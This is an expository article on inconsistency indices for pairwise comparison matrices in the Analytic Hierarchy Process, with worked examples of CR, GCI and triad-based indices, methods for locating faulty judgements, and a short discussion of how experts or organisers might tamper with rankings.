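# Inconsistency indices for pairwise comparison matrices: what they say about reliability and about tampering

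## Pairwise comparison matrices, weights and consistency

A pairwise comparison matrix is a square table of an expert's judgements. The expert compares a set of options two at a time and states how many times better, heavier or more important one is than the other. An analyst uses the table to compute weights, which sum to 1 and rank the options. The expert makes more comparisons than are needed to calculate the weights, so the judgements can contradict one another. An inconsistency index expresses the amount of contradiction as a single number. Practitioners usually read a low number as a sign that they can trust the assessment.

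Strada and Kułakowski (2022), in *Manipulation of individual judgments in the quantitative pairwise comparisons method*, trace pairwise comparison to the medieval philosopher Ramon Llull, who proposed selecting candidates by comparing them two at a time. Such comparisons recorded only who was better. According to Mazurek, Kułakowski and colleagues (2022), in *Some Notes on the Similarity of Priority Vectors*, researchers began to use numbers for how much better in the 1920s, applying them to physical stimuli and chess tournaments. The modern form dates from 1977, when the mathematician Thomas Saaty published the method now known as the Analytic Hierarchy Process, or AHP. People have since used it in strategic planning, environmental studies, risk management, agriculture and manufacturing.

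The AHP splits a decision into levels. Someone choosing a car might care about price, speed and looks. The expert first compares those three criteria with one another, which fills one matrix, and then compares the cars on each criterion, which fills three more. The analyst derives weights from all four matrices, multiplies each car's weight on a criterion by the weight of that criterion, and adds the products for each car. A single decision can therefore rest on many matrices, each with its own contradictions. Some related methods need fewer comparisons. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) describes the best-worst method, in which the expert picks the best and the worst option and compares everything else only with those two.

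### The scale and the reciprocal rule

In *A Scaling Method for Priorities in Hierarchical Structures*, Saaty (1977) asks the expert which of the two items in each pair has more of the property under discussion, and how strongly. The expert rates the strength as a whole number from 1 to 9, where 1 means equal importance, 3 weak importance of one over the other, 5 strong, 7 demonstrated and 9 absolute importance. Even numbers are compromises between adjacent levels.

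Saaty based the nine steps of his scale on the psychologist George Miller's finding that people can compare only about seven objects at once, plus or minus two, before they get confused. He took the upper end of that range and spaced the values one unit apart. He also tried 25 other scales on five problems with known answers, and the 1 to 9 scale gave the closest weights overall. Five problems is little evidence for a standard, and not everyone accepts the scale. Fülöp, Koczkodaj and Szarek (2010), in *A different perspective on a scale for pairwise comparisons*, argue for smaller scales, and theoretical work often allows any positive number as an entry.

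The expert compares each pair of options only once. If the expert judges that A has four times the weight of C, the analyst applies the reciprocal rule and enters 1/4 for C compared with A. Each diagonal entry is 1 because it compares an option with itself. With $n$ options, the expert therefore makes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons, which is six for four options and 36 for nine.

Here is a small case. An expert compares four options, A to D (four bids for a contract, say), and gives these six answers: A outweighs B 2 times, C 4 times and D 6 times; B outweighs C 3 times and D 4 times; C outweighs D 2 times. The full matrix is:

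| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| **B** | 1/2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **C** | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |
| **D** | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The expert's answers look sensible, since all six support the same ranking of A over B over C over D. But the numbers are slightly inconsistent. If A is twice B and B is three times C, then A should be six times C, but the expert said four.

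### What consistency means

Write $a_{ij}$ for the entry in row $i$ and column $j$. A matrix is consistent when every indirect comparison agrees with the direct one:

$$a_{ij}\,a_{jk} = a_{ik} \quad \text{for all } i, j, k.$$

The condition involves three options at a time. Three options together with the three comparisons among them make a triad, the smallest set that can be inconsistent. Two options can't contradict each other, since there is only one answer and its reciprocal. Four options contain four triads, and in the example every one of them fails:

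| Triad | Indirect comparison | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 |
| A, B, D | 2 × 4 = 8 | 6 |
| A, C, D | 4 × 2 = 8 | 6 |
| B, C, D | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 |

These contradictions concern only how strongly the expert prefers one option to another. Greco, Siraj and Lundy (2021), in *Preference Analysis Using Random Spanning Trees*, distinguish this cardinal inconsistency from ordinal inconsistency, in which the expert prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. A cardinally consistent matrix is always ordinally consistent, but an ordinally consistent matrix can be cardinally inconsistent, as A to D show.

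Consistency matters because a consistent matrix carries exactly the same information as a set of weights. Given any positive weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the matrix with entries $a_{ij} = w_i/w_j$ is consistent, since $a_{ij}a_{jk} = (w_i/w_j)(w_j/w_k) = w_i/w_k = a_{ik}$. Conversely, given a consistent matrix, let each option's weight be its entry in the first column, $w_i = a_{i1}$. Then $w_i/w_j = a_{i1}/a_{j1} = a_{i1}a_{1j} = a_{ij}$, where the second equality uses the reciprocal rule and the third uses consistency. These weights are unique up to a common factor, which is fixed by making them sum to 1.

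Any column of a consistent matrix gives the weights, and any sensible method must return them. No set of weights reproduces all the entries of an inconsistent matrix, so we have to choose how to approximate them.

Judgments can contradict each other only when the expert makes more comparisons than are needed to fix the weights. Four options need only three well-chosen comparisons, and $n$ options need $n-1$. *On Orthogonal Projections on the Space of Consistent Pairwise Comparisons Matrices* (2020) attributes inconsistency to the surplus comparisons. In the example, the three comparisons with A give D a weight of 0.087, while the chain from A to B, B to C and C to D gives it 0.048, even though the same expert made all these comparisons in the same session. Dropping the surplus questions would hide the contradiction but would not remove the expert's uncertainty about D.

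### Why honest people contradict themselves

Inconsistency does not require bad faith. The expert answers each question separately, often without looking back at earlier answers, so nothing ensures that the answers agree. Obata and Shiraishi (2026), in *Size Independence of Consistency Index for Pairwise Comparison Matrices*, list lapses of attention, ambiguity and noise in judgement as causes, and note that these can even produce a full cycle of preferences. Saaty expected this and compared it to a tournament, in which one team can lose to a second, the second to a third, and the first can still beat the third.

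Greco and colleagues add that contradictions can arise without any real error, because people's preferences shift with context. Comparing price with looks may bring different considerations to mind than comparing price with speed. They see a contradiction as possible evidence that the expert holds more than one coherent view, and argue that averaging it away loses information.

The scale itself can also cause inconsistency. Suppose an expert's views are coherent, with A 1.7 times B, B 1.7 times C, and therefore A 2.89 times C. Rounded to the nearest whole number, the answers are 2, 2 and 3, which are inconsistent because 2 × 2 is 4. The scale also stops at 9, so an expert who judges A to be 4 times B and B to be 4 times C cannot give the consistent answer of 16 for A and C.

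Few of the matrices that the scale allows are consistent. Each of the six cells above the diagonal in a four-option matrix can take 17 values (1 to 9 and the reciprocals of 2 to 9), which makes 24,137,569 possible matrices. Obata and Shiraishi (2021), in *Computational Study of Characteristic Polynomial of 4th Order PCM in AHP*, checked all of them by computer and counted 343 consistent ones. The exact number seems to be 353, based on a count by hand. If the smallest weight is set to 1, the other three must be whole numbers up to 9, and the larger of any two weights must be a multiple of the smaller. The program may have missed ten matrices because it rounded fractions. Both counts come to about one matrix in 70,000.

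The count shows that perfect consistency on this scale is possible for only a few sets of weights. An expert whose real views imply other weights must misstate at least one of those views slightly. One in 70,000 is not the chance that a careful person ends up consistent, because most of the 24 million matrices are ones no expert would produce.

### Two ways to get weights

Since real matrices are nearly always inconsistent, the method of deriving weights matters. Two are in common use.

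The first is the geometric mean method. Multiply the $n$ entries in an option's row, take the $n$-th root, and divide by the sum of these roots over all the rows:

$$w_i = \frac{\left(\prod_{j} a_{ij}\right)^{1/n}}{\sum_{k}\left(\prod_{j} a_{kj}\right)^{1/n}}.$$

For A to D the calculation fits on a napkin:

| Option | Product of row | Fourth root | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 2.632 | 0.505 |
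| B | 6 | 1.565 | 0.300 |
| C | 1/6 | 0.639 | 0.122 |
| D | 1/48 | 0.380 | 0.073 |

The roots sum to 5.216, and dividing each root by that sum gives the weights in the last column. The ratios between these weights differ a little from the expert's comparisons. The ratio of A to B is 1.68, where the expert said 2, and that of A to D is 6.93, where the expert said 6.

One reason to use this compromise is that it minimises the sum of squared differences between the logarithms of the stated comparisons and the logarithms of the implied ones. Another is its connection with the surplus questions. Three comparisons are enough to give a set of weights if they link all four options, and there are 16 ways to choose them. Each choice gives its own weights, like the two sets that disagreed about D above. The geometric mean of all 16 sets is the same compromise, and Csató and Bozóki report that this holds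 for matrices in general.

Saaty's own method uses the principal eigenvector, and the idea comes from the consistent case. Take row $i$ of a consistent matrix, multiply each entry $w_i/w_j$ by the weight $w_j$, and add up. Each of the $n$ products equals $w_i$, so the total is $n w_i$. Multiplying the matrix by the weights gives the weights back, $n$ times larger. In the language of linear algebra the weights are an eigenvector of the matrix and $n$ is its eigenvalue. An inconsistent matrix no longer has $n$ as its largest eigenvalue, but a theorem of Oskar Perron guarantees that a matrix of positive numbers has a largest eigenvalue with an all-positive eigenvector. Saaty takes that eigenvector as the weights:

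$$A w = \lambda_{\max} w.$$

In practice, one starts with any positive weights, multiplies them by the matrix, rescales the result to sum to 1, and repeats until the weights settle. For A to D this gives 0.504, 0.301, 0.123 and 0.073, within a thousandth of the geometric-mean weights. Saaty's inconsistency index is computed from the amount by which $\lambda_{\max}$ exceeds $n$.

Such close agreement is typical of mildly inconsistent matrices. The two methods agree exactly when the matrix is consistent or when there are only three options, even if the matrix is inconsistent. With four or more options, they can differ. Mazurek and colleagues cite earlier work that found the differences too small for people to notice when inconsistency is low, and they quote a bound on the difference that shrinks to zero as the inconsistency does.

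Small gaps between weights can still decide which option ranks first, and with the eigenvector method the winner can depend on how the question is asked. Bozóki and Csató (2026), in *Theoretical properties of the eigenvector method*, point out that one could just as well ask the expert how much *worse* each option is, which flips the matrix across its diagonal. One would expect this to reverse the ranking, but with the eigenvector it may not. In one of their examples, with five options, the eigenvector puts the second option first, at 38.96 per cent against 36.57 for its rival. Asking the question the other way round puts the rival first, at 40.64 against 36.42. The matrix in this example is within Saaty's proposed limit on inconsistency. The geometric mean method avoids the problem because flipping the matrix turns each row's mean into its reciprocal, which reverses the ranking exactly.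 When a close ranking comes without its matrix, it helps to know which method produced it.

### Who could tamper

The discussion so far assumes that the expert acts in good faith. Strada and Kułakowski drop that assumption and consider tampering, which means deliberately stating or altering comparisons so that the ranking departs from what the expert believes. The aim is usually to raise one option, called the promoted option. They distinguish three people who might tamper.

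An expert can manipulate the result by giving insincere answers. Many AHP applications have only one expert, so no other expert's judgements offset the false ones. The person who organises the session can add or remove criteria, drop comparisons, change the order of the questions, or decide which experts to admit. An outsider, whom Strada and Kułakowski call the grafter, may pay either of them. In their model the grafter pays a fixed price for each altered comparison, however large the alteration, and so wants as few alterations as possible. A grafter may also have a limited budget, or accept only a certain risk of discovery.

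An expert's false answers are entries in the matrix, so in principle someone can look for them there. But an organiser who excludes an unwelcome expert or drops a criterion may leave every remaining matrix exactly as its honest author filled it in, and then no calculation on those matrices will reveal the manipulation.

Strada and Kułakowski also point out that an analyst can reject a pairwise comparison matrix for being too inconsistent, whereas an election must count every valid ballot, whatever the voter's motives or logic. A tamperer therefore has to move the promoted option up the ranking while keeping the matrix consistent enough to be accepted.

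## Computing how inconsistent a matrix is

Nearly every inconsistency index is zero when the matrix is consistent and grows as the expert's answers contradict one another more. Saaty's index is computed from an eigenvalue, the geometric consistency index from the gaps between the answers and the fitted weights, and the Koczkodaj and Peláez-Lamata indices from the triads. With four options, each index takes a few minutes to compute on a pocket calculator, so the matrix of options A to D can serve as the example for all of them.

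### The eigenvalue: CI and CR

Saaty's consistency index, CI, measures how far contradictions have pushed the largest eigenvalue above $n$, the number of options:

$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - n}{n-1}.$$

CI divides by $n-1$ because it is the average, with the sign reversed, of the $n-1$ eigenvalues other than $\lambda_{\max}$. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is $n$ here because every diagonal entry is 1, so the others add up to $n - \lambda_{\max}$. In a consistent matrix, $\lambda_{\max} = n$ and the others are all zero.

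We can estimate $\lambda_{\max}$ by hand using the four roots from the geometric mean method. We multiply the matrix by the column of roots, then divide each entry of the product by the root in the same row.

| Option | Root | Matrix times roots | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.632 | 10.598 | 4.026 |
| B | 1.565 | 6.318 | 4.037 |
| C | 0.639 | 2.579 | 4.036 |
| D | 0.380 | 1.529 | 4.025 |

If the matrix were consistent, all four quotients would be exactly 4. The largest eigenvalue always lies between the smallest and largest quotients, and here the average of the quotients, 4.031, matches it to three decimals. CI is therefore (4.031 − 4)/3, or 0.0103.

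There is also an exact route, through the characteristic polynomial, whose roots are the eigenvalues. Obata and Shiraishi give its coefficients for a pairwise comparison matrix. For four options it is

$$\lambda^4 - 4\lambda^3 + c_3\lambda + \det A = 0.$$

The coefficient of $\lambda^2$ is always zero, so $c_3$ is the first one that depends on the expert's answers. It is the sum of $2 - r - 1/r$ over all triads, where $r$ is the triad's indirect comparison divided by its direct one. For A to D, $c_3$ is −0.5, the determinant is −1/72, and the largest root is 4.0310.

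A CI of 0.0103 means little on its own. Saaty compared it with the CI of matrices filled in at random. Ágoston and Csató (2021), in *Inconsistency thresholds for incomplete pairwise comparison matrices*, set out the procedure: draw each entry above the diagonal independently from the 17 values of the scale, all equally likely, fill in the reciprocals, compute CI, repeat many times and take the mean. The mean is the random index, RI, and the consistency ratio is

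$$CR = \frac{CI}{RI}.$$

The random index rises with the number of options, so a raw CI for four options should not be compared with one for eight.

| Options | RI in Saaty's books | RI from later simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.884 |
| 5 | 1.12 | 1.109 |
| 6 | 1.24 | 1.249 |
| 7 | 1.32 | 1.341 |
| 8 | 1.41 | 1.404 |
| 9 | 1.45 | 1.451 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 1.486 |

Saaty's values are taken from Obata and Shiraishi, who reprint them. In the last column, the values for four or more options are the ones Ágoston and Csató use. They reproduced the values for four to seven options by simulating a million random matrices of each size. The value for three options is Forman's, as quoted in *A Statistical Criterion of Consistency in the Analytic Hierarchy Process*. Published tables differ because researchers simulated different numbers of matrices in different ways. Saaty's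 first averages, in 1977, used only 50 matrices of each size, according to Fedrizzi and Ferrari in *A Chi-square-based inconsistency index for pairwise comparison matrices*.

The CR of A to D is 0.0117 with a random index of 0.884, and 0.0115 with Saaty's 0.90. The expert's judgements are therefore a little over one per cent as inconsistent as the average random matrix, far below Saaty's limit of 0.1. The choice of random index hardly matters here, but it can matter with three options. Suppose an expert says that A is 2 times B, B is 4 times C, and A is 3 times C. The CI is 0.054. A random index of 0.58 gives a CR of 0.093, which passes, while 0.52 gives 0.104, which fails. Anyone who receives a CR close to the limit should ask which random index was used.

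The table also applies only when the expert answered every question. When some answers are missing, software usually fills the gaps with whatever values make $\lambda_{\max}$ smallest. This makes the CI as low as possible, so dividing it by the ordinary random index gives a CR that is too low. Ágoston and Csató therefore simulated random matrices with gaps. For four options, the random index drops from 0.884 to 0.583 with one comparison missing and to 0.306 with two. With $m$ comparisons missing, the random index is approximately the ordinary one multiplied by $1 - 2m/((n-1)(n-2))$.

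### The distance from the fitted weights: GCI

Saaty's index uses an eigenvalue that most people cannot picture. The geometric consistency index, GCI, has a plainer basis. Derive the weights with the geometric mean method, and ask how far each answer is from the ratio of weights that is supposed to represent it:

$$e_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{w_j}{w_i}.$$

This is the stated comparison divided by the one that the weights imply. *Detection of Decision-Making Manipulation in the Pairwise Comparison Method* (2024) uses the name error matrix for the table of all these quotients. For a consistent matrix every entry is 1. For A to D it looks like this:

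| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| **B** | 0.84 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.97 |
| **C** | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1 | 1.19 |
| **D** | 1.15 | 1.03 | 0.84 | 1 |

The expert judged that A outweighs B by a factor of 2, but the ratio of their weights is 1.68, so the entry is 2/1.68 = 1.19. An entry below 1 above the diagonal means that the expert's ratio is lower than the ratio of the weights, as with A and D.

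GCI takes the natural logarithm of each entry above the diagonal, squares it, adds up the squares and scales the sum:

$$GCI = \frac{2}{(n-1)(n-2)} \sum_{i<j} \ln^2 e_{ij}.$$

On a logarithmic scale, an answer that is 1.2 times too high is as far off as one that is 1.2 times too low. The six squares for A to D are 0.0300, 0.0009, 0.0207, 0.0411, 0.0009 and 0.0300. They add up to 0.1236, and one third of that is 0.0412.

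The scaling factor in GCI divides the sum of squares by the number of surplus comparisons, which is $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ in general and three here, just as a statistician divides the squared residuals of a fitted line by the degrees of freedom. If each answer is the true ratio multiplied by a random error, the square root of GCI estimates the typical size of that error. For A to D it is 0.20, so a typical answer is off by a factor of about 1.2. I know of no equally direct interpretation of CR.

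Crawford and Williams suggested the measure in 1985 for use with the geometric mean method, and Aguarón and Moreno-Jiménez formalised it in their 2003 paper *The geometric consistency index*.

### The triads: Koczkodaj and Peláez-Lamata

The other two indices don't require weights. They are calculated from the ratio $r$ of the indirect comparison to the direct one in each of the four triads.

| Triad | Indirect | Direct | $r$ | $1 - \min(r, 1/r)$ | $r + 1/r - 2$ |
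|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| A, B, D | 8 | 6 | 1.33 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| A, C, D | 8 | 6 | 1.33 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| B, C, D | 6 | 4 | 1.50 | 0.333 | 0.167 |

The Koczkodaj index takes the second-last column and keeps only its largest value:

$$K = \max_{\text{triads}}\,\bigl[\,1 - \min(r,\ 1/r)\,\bigr].$$

For A to D the index is 0.333, because in the worst triads one route gives 6 and the other gives 4, which is a third less. The index can't exceed 1, which makes it easy to read.

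The Peláez-Lamata index averages the last column:

$$CI^* = \frac{6}{n(n-1)(n-2)} \sum_{\text{triads}}\left(r + \frac1r - 2\right).$$

Here that is 0.125. The expression in brackets is the determinant of the triad's three-by-three matrix, which is zero when the triad is consistent, and positive otherwise.

*On Inconsistency Indices and Inconsistency Axioms in Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) points out that an index that takes the maximum over triads ignores every change outside the most inconsistent triad. In the example, the Koczkodaj index would have been 0.333 whether the expert answered 6, 7, 8 or 9 when comparing A with D, while the Peláez-Lamata index would have fallen from 0.125 at 6 to 0.083 at 8. But an average can be low even when one triad is very inconsistent, if many others are consistent.

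A matrix comparing $n$ options has $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ triads, which is 84 for nine options, and a computer can easily check them all. *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties* (Rutka and Smarzewski, 2026) proposes a Koczkodaj-type index that uses only some of the triads, chosen to form a Steiner system, in which each comparison occurs exactly once. For nine options that means 12 triads. I would not use this index to conclude that a single matrix is consistent, because all 12 chosen triads can be consistent while some of the other 72 are not.

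### How the indices are related

With three options there is only one triad, and everything depends on a single quantity. Csató and Bozóki call the larger of $r$ and $1/r$ the natural measure of a triad's inconsistency, and report that almost all indices are functions of it. Write $t$ for that measure. Then

$$K = 1 - \frac1t, \qquad CI^* = t + \frac1t - 2, \qquad GCI = \frac{(\ln t)^2}{3}, \qquad CI = \frac{t^{1/3} + t^{-1/3} - 2}{2}.$$

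All four increase with $t$, so they can never disagree about which of two triads is worse.

| $t$ | Koczkodaj | Peláez-Lamata | GCI | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.055 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.160 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 2.250 | 0.641 | 0.109 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 6.125 | 1.441 | 0.250 |

*On Saaty's and Koczkodaj's inconsistencies of pairwise comparison matrices* (Bozóki and Rapcsák, 2008) works out the one-to-one correspondence between CR and the Koczkodaj index in this case.

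With four or more options some of the kinship survives. Brunelli, Critch and Fedrizzi (2012), in *A note on the proportionality between some consistency indices in the AHP*, proved two exact relations. One is that the Peláez-Lamata index is a multiple of the polynomial coefficient $c_3$, which Shiraishi, Obata and Daigo had proposed as an index in its own right:

$$c_3 = -\binom{n}{3}\, CI^*.$$

Here $\binom{n}{3}$ is the number of triads. For A to D, four triads times 0.125 gives the 0.5 found above. These two indices are proportional because both are sums of the same terms. GCI is also proportional to an index computed from triads, which is less obvious because GCI is computed from fitted weights. In the notation used here, GCI is exactly one third of the average of $(\ln r)^2$ over all triads. For A to D that average is 0.1236, and a third of it is again 0.0412.

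The proof uses a fact that also matters for locating errors. If the weights come from the geometric mean method, the error of a comparison is the $n$-th root of a product with one factor for each triad containing it. Each factor is the direct comparison divided by the indirect one through the triad's third option. Measuring how far the comparisons are from the ratios of the weights is therefore a way of pooling the triads.

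CI is not proportional to either, but for mild inconsistency it comes close. The terms of the polynomial after $c_3$ are then tiny, and dropping them gives

$$CI \approx \frac{n-2}{6n}\, CI^*.$$

For four options the factor is 1/12, and 0.125/12 is 0.0104, close to the true CI of 0.0103. Brunelli and colleagues conclude that two proportional indices do not count as two pieces of evidence. Similarly, an analyst who reports a low CI, a low GCI and a low Peláez-Lamata index for a nearly consistent matrix has given much the same evidence three times.

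The Koczkodaj index can rank matrices in the opposite order from the other indices. Brunelli (2016), in *Recent advances on inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons*, compares two patterns, which I illustrate here with five options. In one matrix, all answers are 1 except a single 2.1, so three of the ten triads are inconsistent. In the other, 1s and 2s alternate so that all ten triads are inconsistent, each with $t = 2$. The Koczkodaj index is higher for the first matrix, 0.524 against 0.500. The Peláez-Lamata index is almost three times higher for the second, 0.500 against 0.173.

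### The wider family

*A survey of inconsistency indices for pairwise comparisons* (Brunelli, 2018) lists sixteen indices, and there are more. Most measure how far a matrix departs from some property that only consistent matrices have.

- The harmonic consistency index uses column sums. In a consistent matrix their harmonic mean equals $n$, and in any other it is larger. For A to D the harmonic mean is 4.019 and the index, after scaling, is 0.008.
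- The chi-square index of Fedrizzi and Ferrari treats the matrix like a table of counts in statistics. The expected value of each cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total, and a consistent matrix matches these expectations exactly. Like Saaty, they divide by the average over random matrices. A to D scores 0.013, close to its CR. In their own four-option example the index was 0.035 and the CR 0.025.
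- Several indices measure a distance to a consistent matrix. Barzilai's relative error divides the squared logarithmic gaps that GCI uses by the squared logarithms of the answers themselves, which keeps it between 0 and 1. For A to D it is 0.013. Gass and Rapcsák take the distance to the nearest matrix of rank one, where all columns are proportional.
- Ordinal measures ignore strengths and count only the ordinal contradictions, of which A to D has none.

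The survey also includes Grzybowski's variant of the Koczkodaj index, which uses the mean over triads instead of the maximum. For A to D, this gives 0.292.

### Why one number does not locate the bad comparison

Suppose a second expert judges four other options. Five of the six answers agree perfectly with one another, and the sixth is 1.64 times the value they imply.

| Index | A to D | One answer 1.64 times too high |
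|---|---|---|
| CI | 0.0103 | 0.0103 |
| CR | 0.0117 | 0.0116 |
| GCI | 0.0412 | 0.0408 |
| Peláez-Lamata | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Koczkodaj | 0.333 | 0.390 |

Four of the five indices are nearly the same for the two matrices. Yet in one matrix every triad is inconsistent, while in the other a single answer causes all the inconsistency and two of the four triads are perfectly consistent. A sum or an average doesn't show where the inconsistency is. Obata and Shiraishi make the same observation for larger matrices, where a poor score can come from a few very inconsistent parts or from moderate inconsistency everywhere.

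The Koczkodaj index is a partial exception, as *Detection of Decision-Making Manipulation in the Pairwise Comparison Method* notes. Software that computes the maximum can also report which triad produced it. That narrows the search to three comparisons but doesn't identify the one at fault. With only three options, no method can identify it. For example, if A is 2 times B, B is 3 times C and A is 4 times C, changing any one of the answers restores consistency, and with geometric-mean weights all three have errors of the same size.

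A wrong answer is easier to find in a larger matrix because each comparison belongs to $n-2$ triads, as Brunelli notes in the 2016 commentary. The wrong answer should therefore make several triads inconsistent, and the method is to look for the comparison they share.

### Finding the comparison behind a bad score

In the matrix for A to D, the two worst triads are A, B, C and B, C, D. They share the comparison of B with C, where the expert answered 3 but the indirect routes through A and D both give 2. Changing the 3 to a 2 makes both triads consistent. The two triads that are still inconsistent share the comparison of A with D, where the expert answered 6 but both indirect routes give 8. Changing the 6 to an 8 makes the whole matrix consistent, with weights in the proportion 8 : 4 : 2 : 1. No single change or other pair of changes achieves this.

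The error matrix gives the same first step but a different second one. Its largest entry above the diagonal, 1.22, is for B and C. The next largest, both 1.19, are for A and B and for C and D, although those answers fit the 8 : 4 : 2 : 1 pattern exactly. The answer for A and D does not fit the pattern, yet its entry is only 1.15. Correct answers can look wrong in this way because the wrong answers have already distorted the weights. Errors can also cancel. The entry for A and C is 0.97, close to the 1 that would mean no error, but that comparison belongs to two inconsistent triads. One triad implies a value of 6 and the other a value of 3, and the expert's answer of 4 lies in between. It is safer to correct one comparison at a time and recompute than to use the error matrix to identify all the wrong answers at once.

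A grosser contradiction is easier to find. Obata and Shiraishi print a matrix for five options, which they use to show what happens when one option is left out:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| **2** | 1/3 | 1 | 1/7 | 1/5 | 1/7 |
| **3** | 3 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **4** | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| **5** | 5 | 7 | 1/5 | 3 | 1 |

Its CR is 0.17, its Peláez-Lamata index 2.48 and its Koczkodaj index 0.933. The worst triad is (3, 4, 5), with $t = 15$, followed by (1, 3, 5) with 8.3 and (2, 3, 5) with 5. No other triad has $t$ above 2.2. The three worst triads all contain options 3 and 5, and they account for 92 per cent of the Peláez-Lamata total. The expert said that option 3 weighs five times as much as option 5. The indirect comparisons through options 1, 2 and 4 give ratios of 0.6, 1 and 0.33, so none of them puts option 3 ahead.

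Leaving out one option at a time and recomputing the index also locates bad comparisons, and it works with any index. Obata and Shiraishi suggest this because a matrix should become more consistent when it loses an option involved in a bad comparison. They prove that the Peláez-Lamata index of the full matrix always equals its average over the reduced matrices, which makes that index well suited to the method.

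| Option left out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peláez-Lamata index of the rest | 4.25 | 4.97 | 0.48 | 2.58 | 0.13 |

The index drops sharply when either option 3 or option 5 is removed, so the comparison between them is the likely source of the inconsistency. It also has the largest discrepancy in the error matrix. The stated 5 is 3.6 times the value the weights imply, while the next largest discrepancy, for options 4 and 5, is a factor of 2.3. If the answer had been 1/2 instead of 5, the CR would have been about 0.025. The expert, or whoever typed in the answers, may have confused a 5 with a 1/5 and also overstated the strength a little, but the arithmetic can't establish that.

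An analyst can also check for inconsistency while the expert is still answering. Csató and Bozóki describe an experiment in which someone compared six summer houses in pairs. They recomputed the CR after each answer, filling in the missing comparisons with the values that made it lowest. With the ordinary random index, the CR stayed under 0.1 throughout. With the random index for incomplete matrices, it jumped at the seventh answer, which gave house 2 seven times the weight of house 4, and they conclude that this answer is worth reconsidering.

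The finished matrix suggests that the odd answer is the fifth, which put house 5 at three times house 6. The four indirect routes give 0.7, 0.4, 1 and 1, and the error is 2.6, the largest in the matrix. The answer that house 2 is 7 times house 4 is unremarkable, since the routes through the other four houses give 3.5, 5, 15 and 6, and its entry in the error matrix is 1.07. Until the seventh answer, no other chain of comparisons connected houses 5 and 6, so nothing could contradict the fifth answer. The seventh closed a loop through houses 1, 2, 4, 6 and 5, which made the conflict visible. A jump during the session therefore shows that some answer in the newly closed loop is out of line, but not necessarily the latest one.

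Software can also propose corrections. Brunelli's survey describes methods that rank comparisons by how strongly changing them affects CI, search for the nearest matrix with an acceptable score, or find the smallest number of answers to change. Researchers disagree about whether automatic corrections make the result more reliable. It is sounder to use all these calculations to choose which question to ask the expert again, without suggesting the answer.

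## Choosing an index and an acceptance threshold

Asking an expert to revise answers takes time, so an analyst needs a rule for when an inconsistency score is high enough to justify it. Analysts usually apply an acceptance threshold and use any matrix that scores below it. If a matrix scores above it, the expert revises the answers or the analyst drops the matrix. The common thresholds are conventions, and they sometimes differ widely because researchers disagree about what an index should measure.

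### Where the cut-offs come from

Saaty originally proposed accepting a matrix if its CI was 0.1 or less, a number that Obata and Shiraishi point out had no theoretical basis. He later applied the 0.1 limit to CR instead, since the same CI might mean different things for three options and for nine. A CR of 0.1 is a CI of 0.052 for three options, 0.088 for four, 0.111 for five and 0.145 for nine, so the limit became tighter for three or four options and looser for five or more. Under this rule, a matrix's CI can be at most a tenth of the average for random matrices, but no theorem shows that a tenth is a better limit than a twentieth. Bose's (2025) *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* gives the usual CR limits as 0.05 for three or four options and 0.10 for more.

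Koczkodaj proposed a limit of 1/3 for the index named after him, as Brunelli reports. For a triad, this means that the indirect comparison may be at most 1.5 times the direct one, or the other way round. Suppose an expert says that A is 2 times B and B is 2 times C, which implies 4 for A against C. The rules then leave the expert very different amounts of room:

| Rule | Whole-number answers for A against C that pass |
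|---|---|
| CR at most 0.1 | 2 to 9 |
| CR at most 0.05 | 3 to 7 |
| Koczkodaj index at most 1/3 | 3 to 6 |

Any answer that puts A ahead of C, however slightly, passes Saaty's rule. The two rules differ just as much with four options. The matrix of A to D has a CR of 0.0117, less than an eighth of Saaty's limit, but its Koczkodaj index of 0.333 is exactly at Koczkodaj's limit.

The cut-offs for GCI inherit Saaty's number. Aguarón and Moreno-Jiménez, in their 2003 paper, looked for the GCI that corresponds to a CR of 0.1, and analysts usually quote the results as 0.31 for three options, 0.35 for four and 0.37 for more. A short calculation reproduces them. When contradictions are mild, $r + 1/r - 2$ is nearly equal to $(\ln r)^2$, so the Peláez-Lamata index is about three times GCI. Substituting this into the approximation that links CI to the Peláez-Lamata index gives

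$$CI \approx \frac{n-2}{2n}\,GCI, \qquad\text{so a CR of 0.1 means}\qquad GCI \approx 0.1\,RI\cdot\frac{2n}{n-2}.$$

With the simulated random indices, this is 0.312 for three options, 0.354 for four, and between 0.370 and 0.376 for five to ten.

These figures also show how lenient Saaty's rule is. At its limit, a GCI of 0.37, an expert's answers are typically off by a factor of about 1.8, estimated as before from the square root. This means they are typically almost twice, or little more than half, what they should be.

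Bose objects to random matrices as a benchmark because no decision-maker fills in a table at random. He instead simulated 180,000 matrices that he calls logical, for four to twelve options. For each one, he drew random weights, computed their ratios, and replaced each ratio above 1 with a random choice among the five nearest values on the scale. He then counted how often a triad, taken alone, reverses the order that two options have in the full matrix, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the matrices into a consistent and an inconsistent group. A classifier based on these reversals reached 97 per cent accuracy, against 50 per cent for CR.

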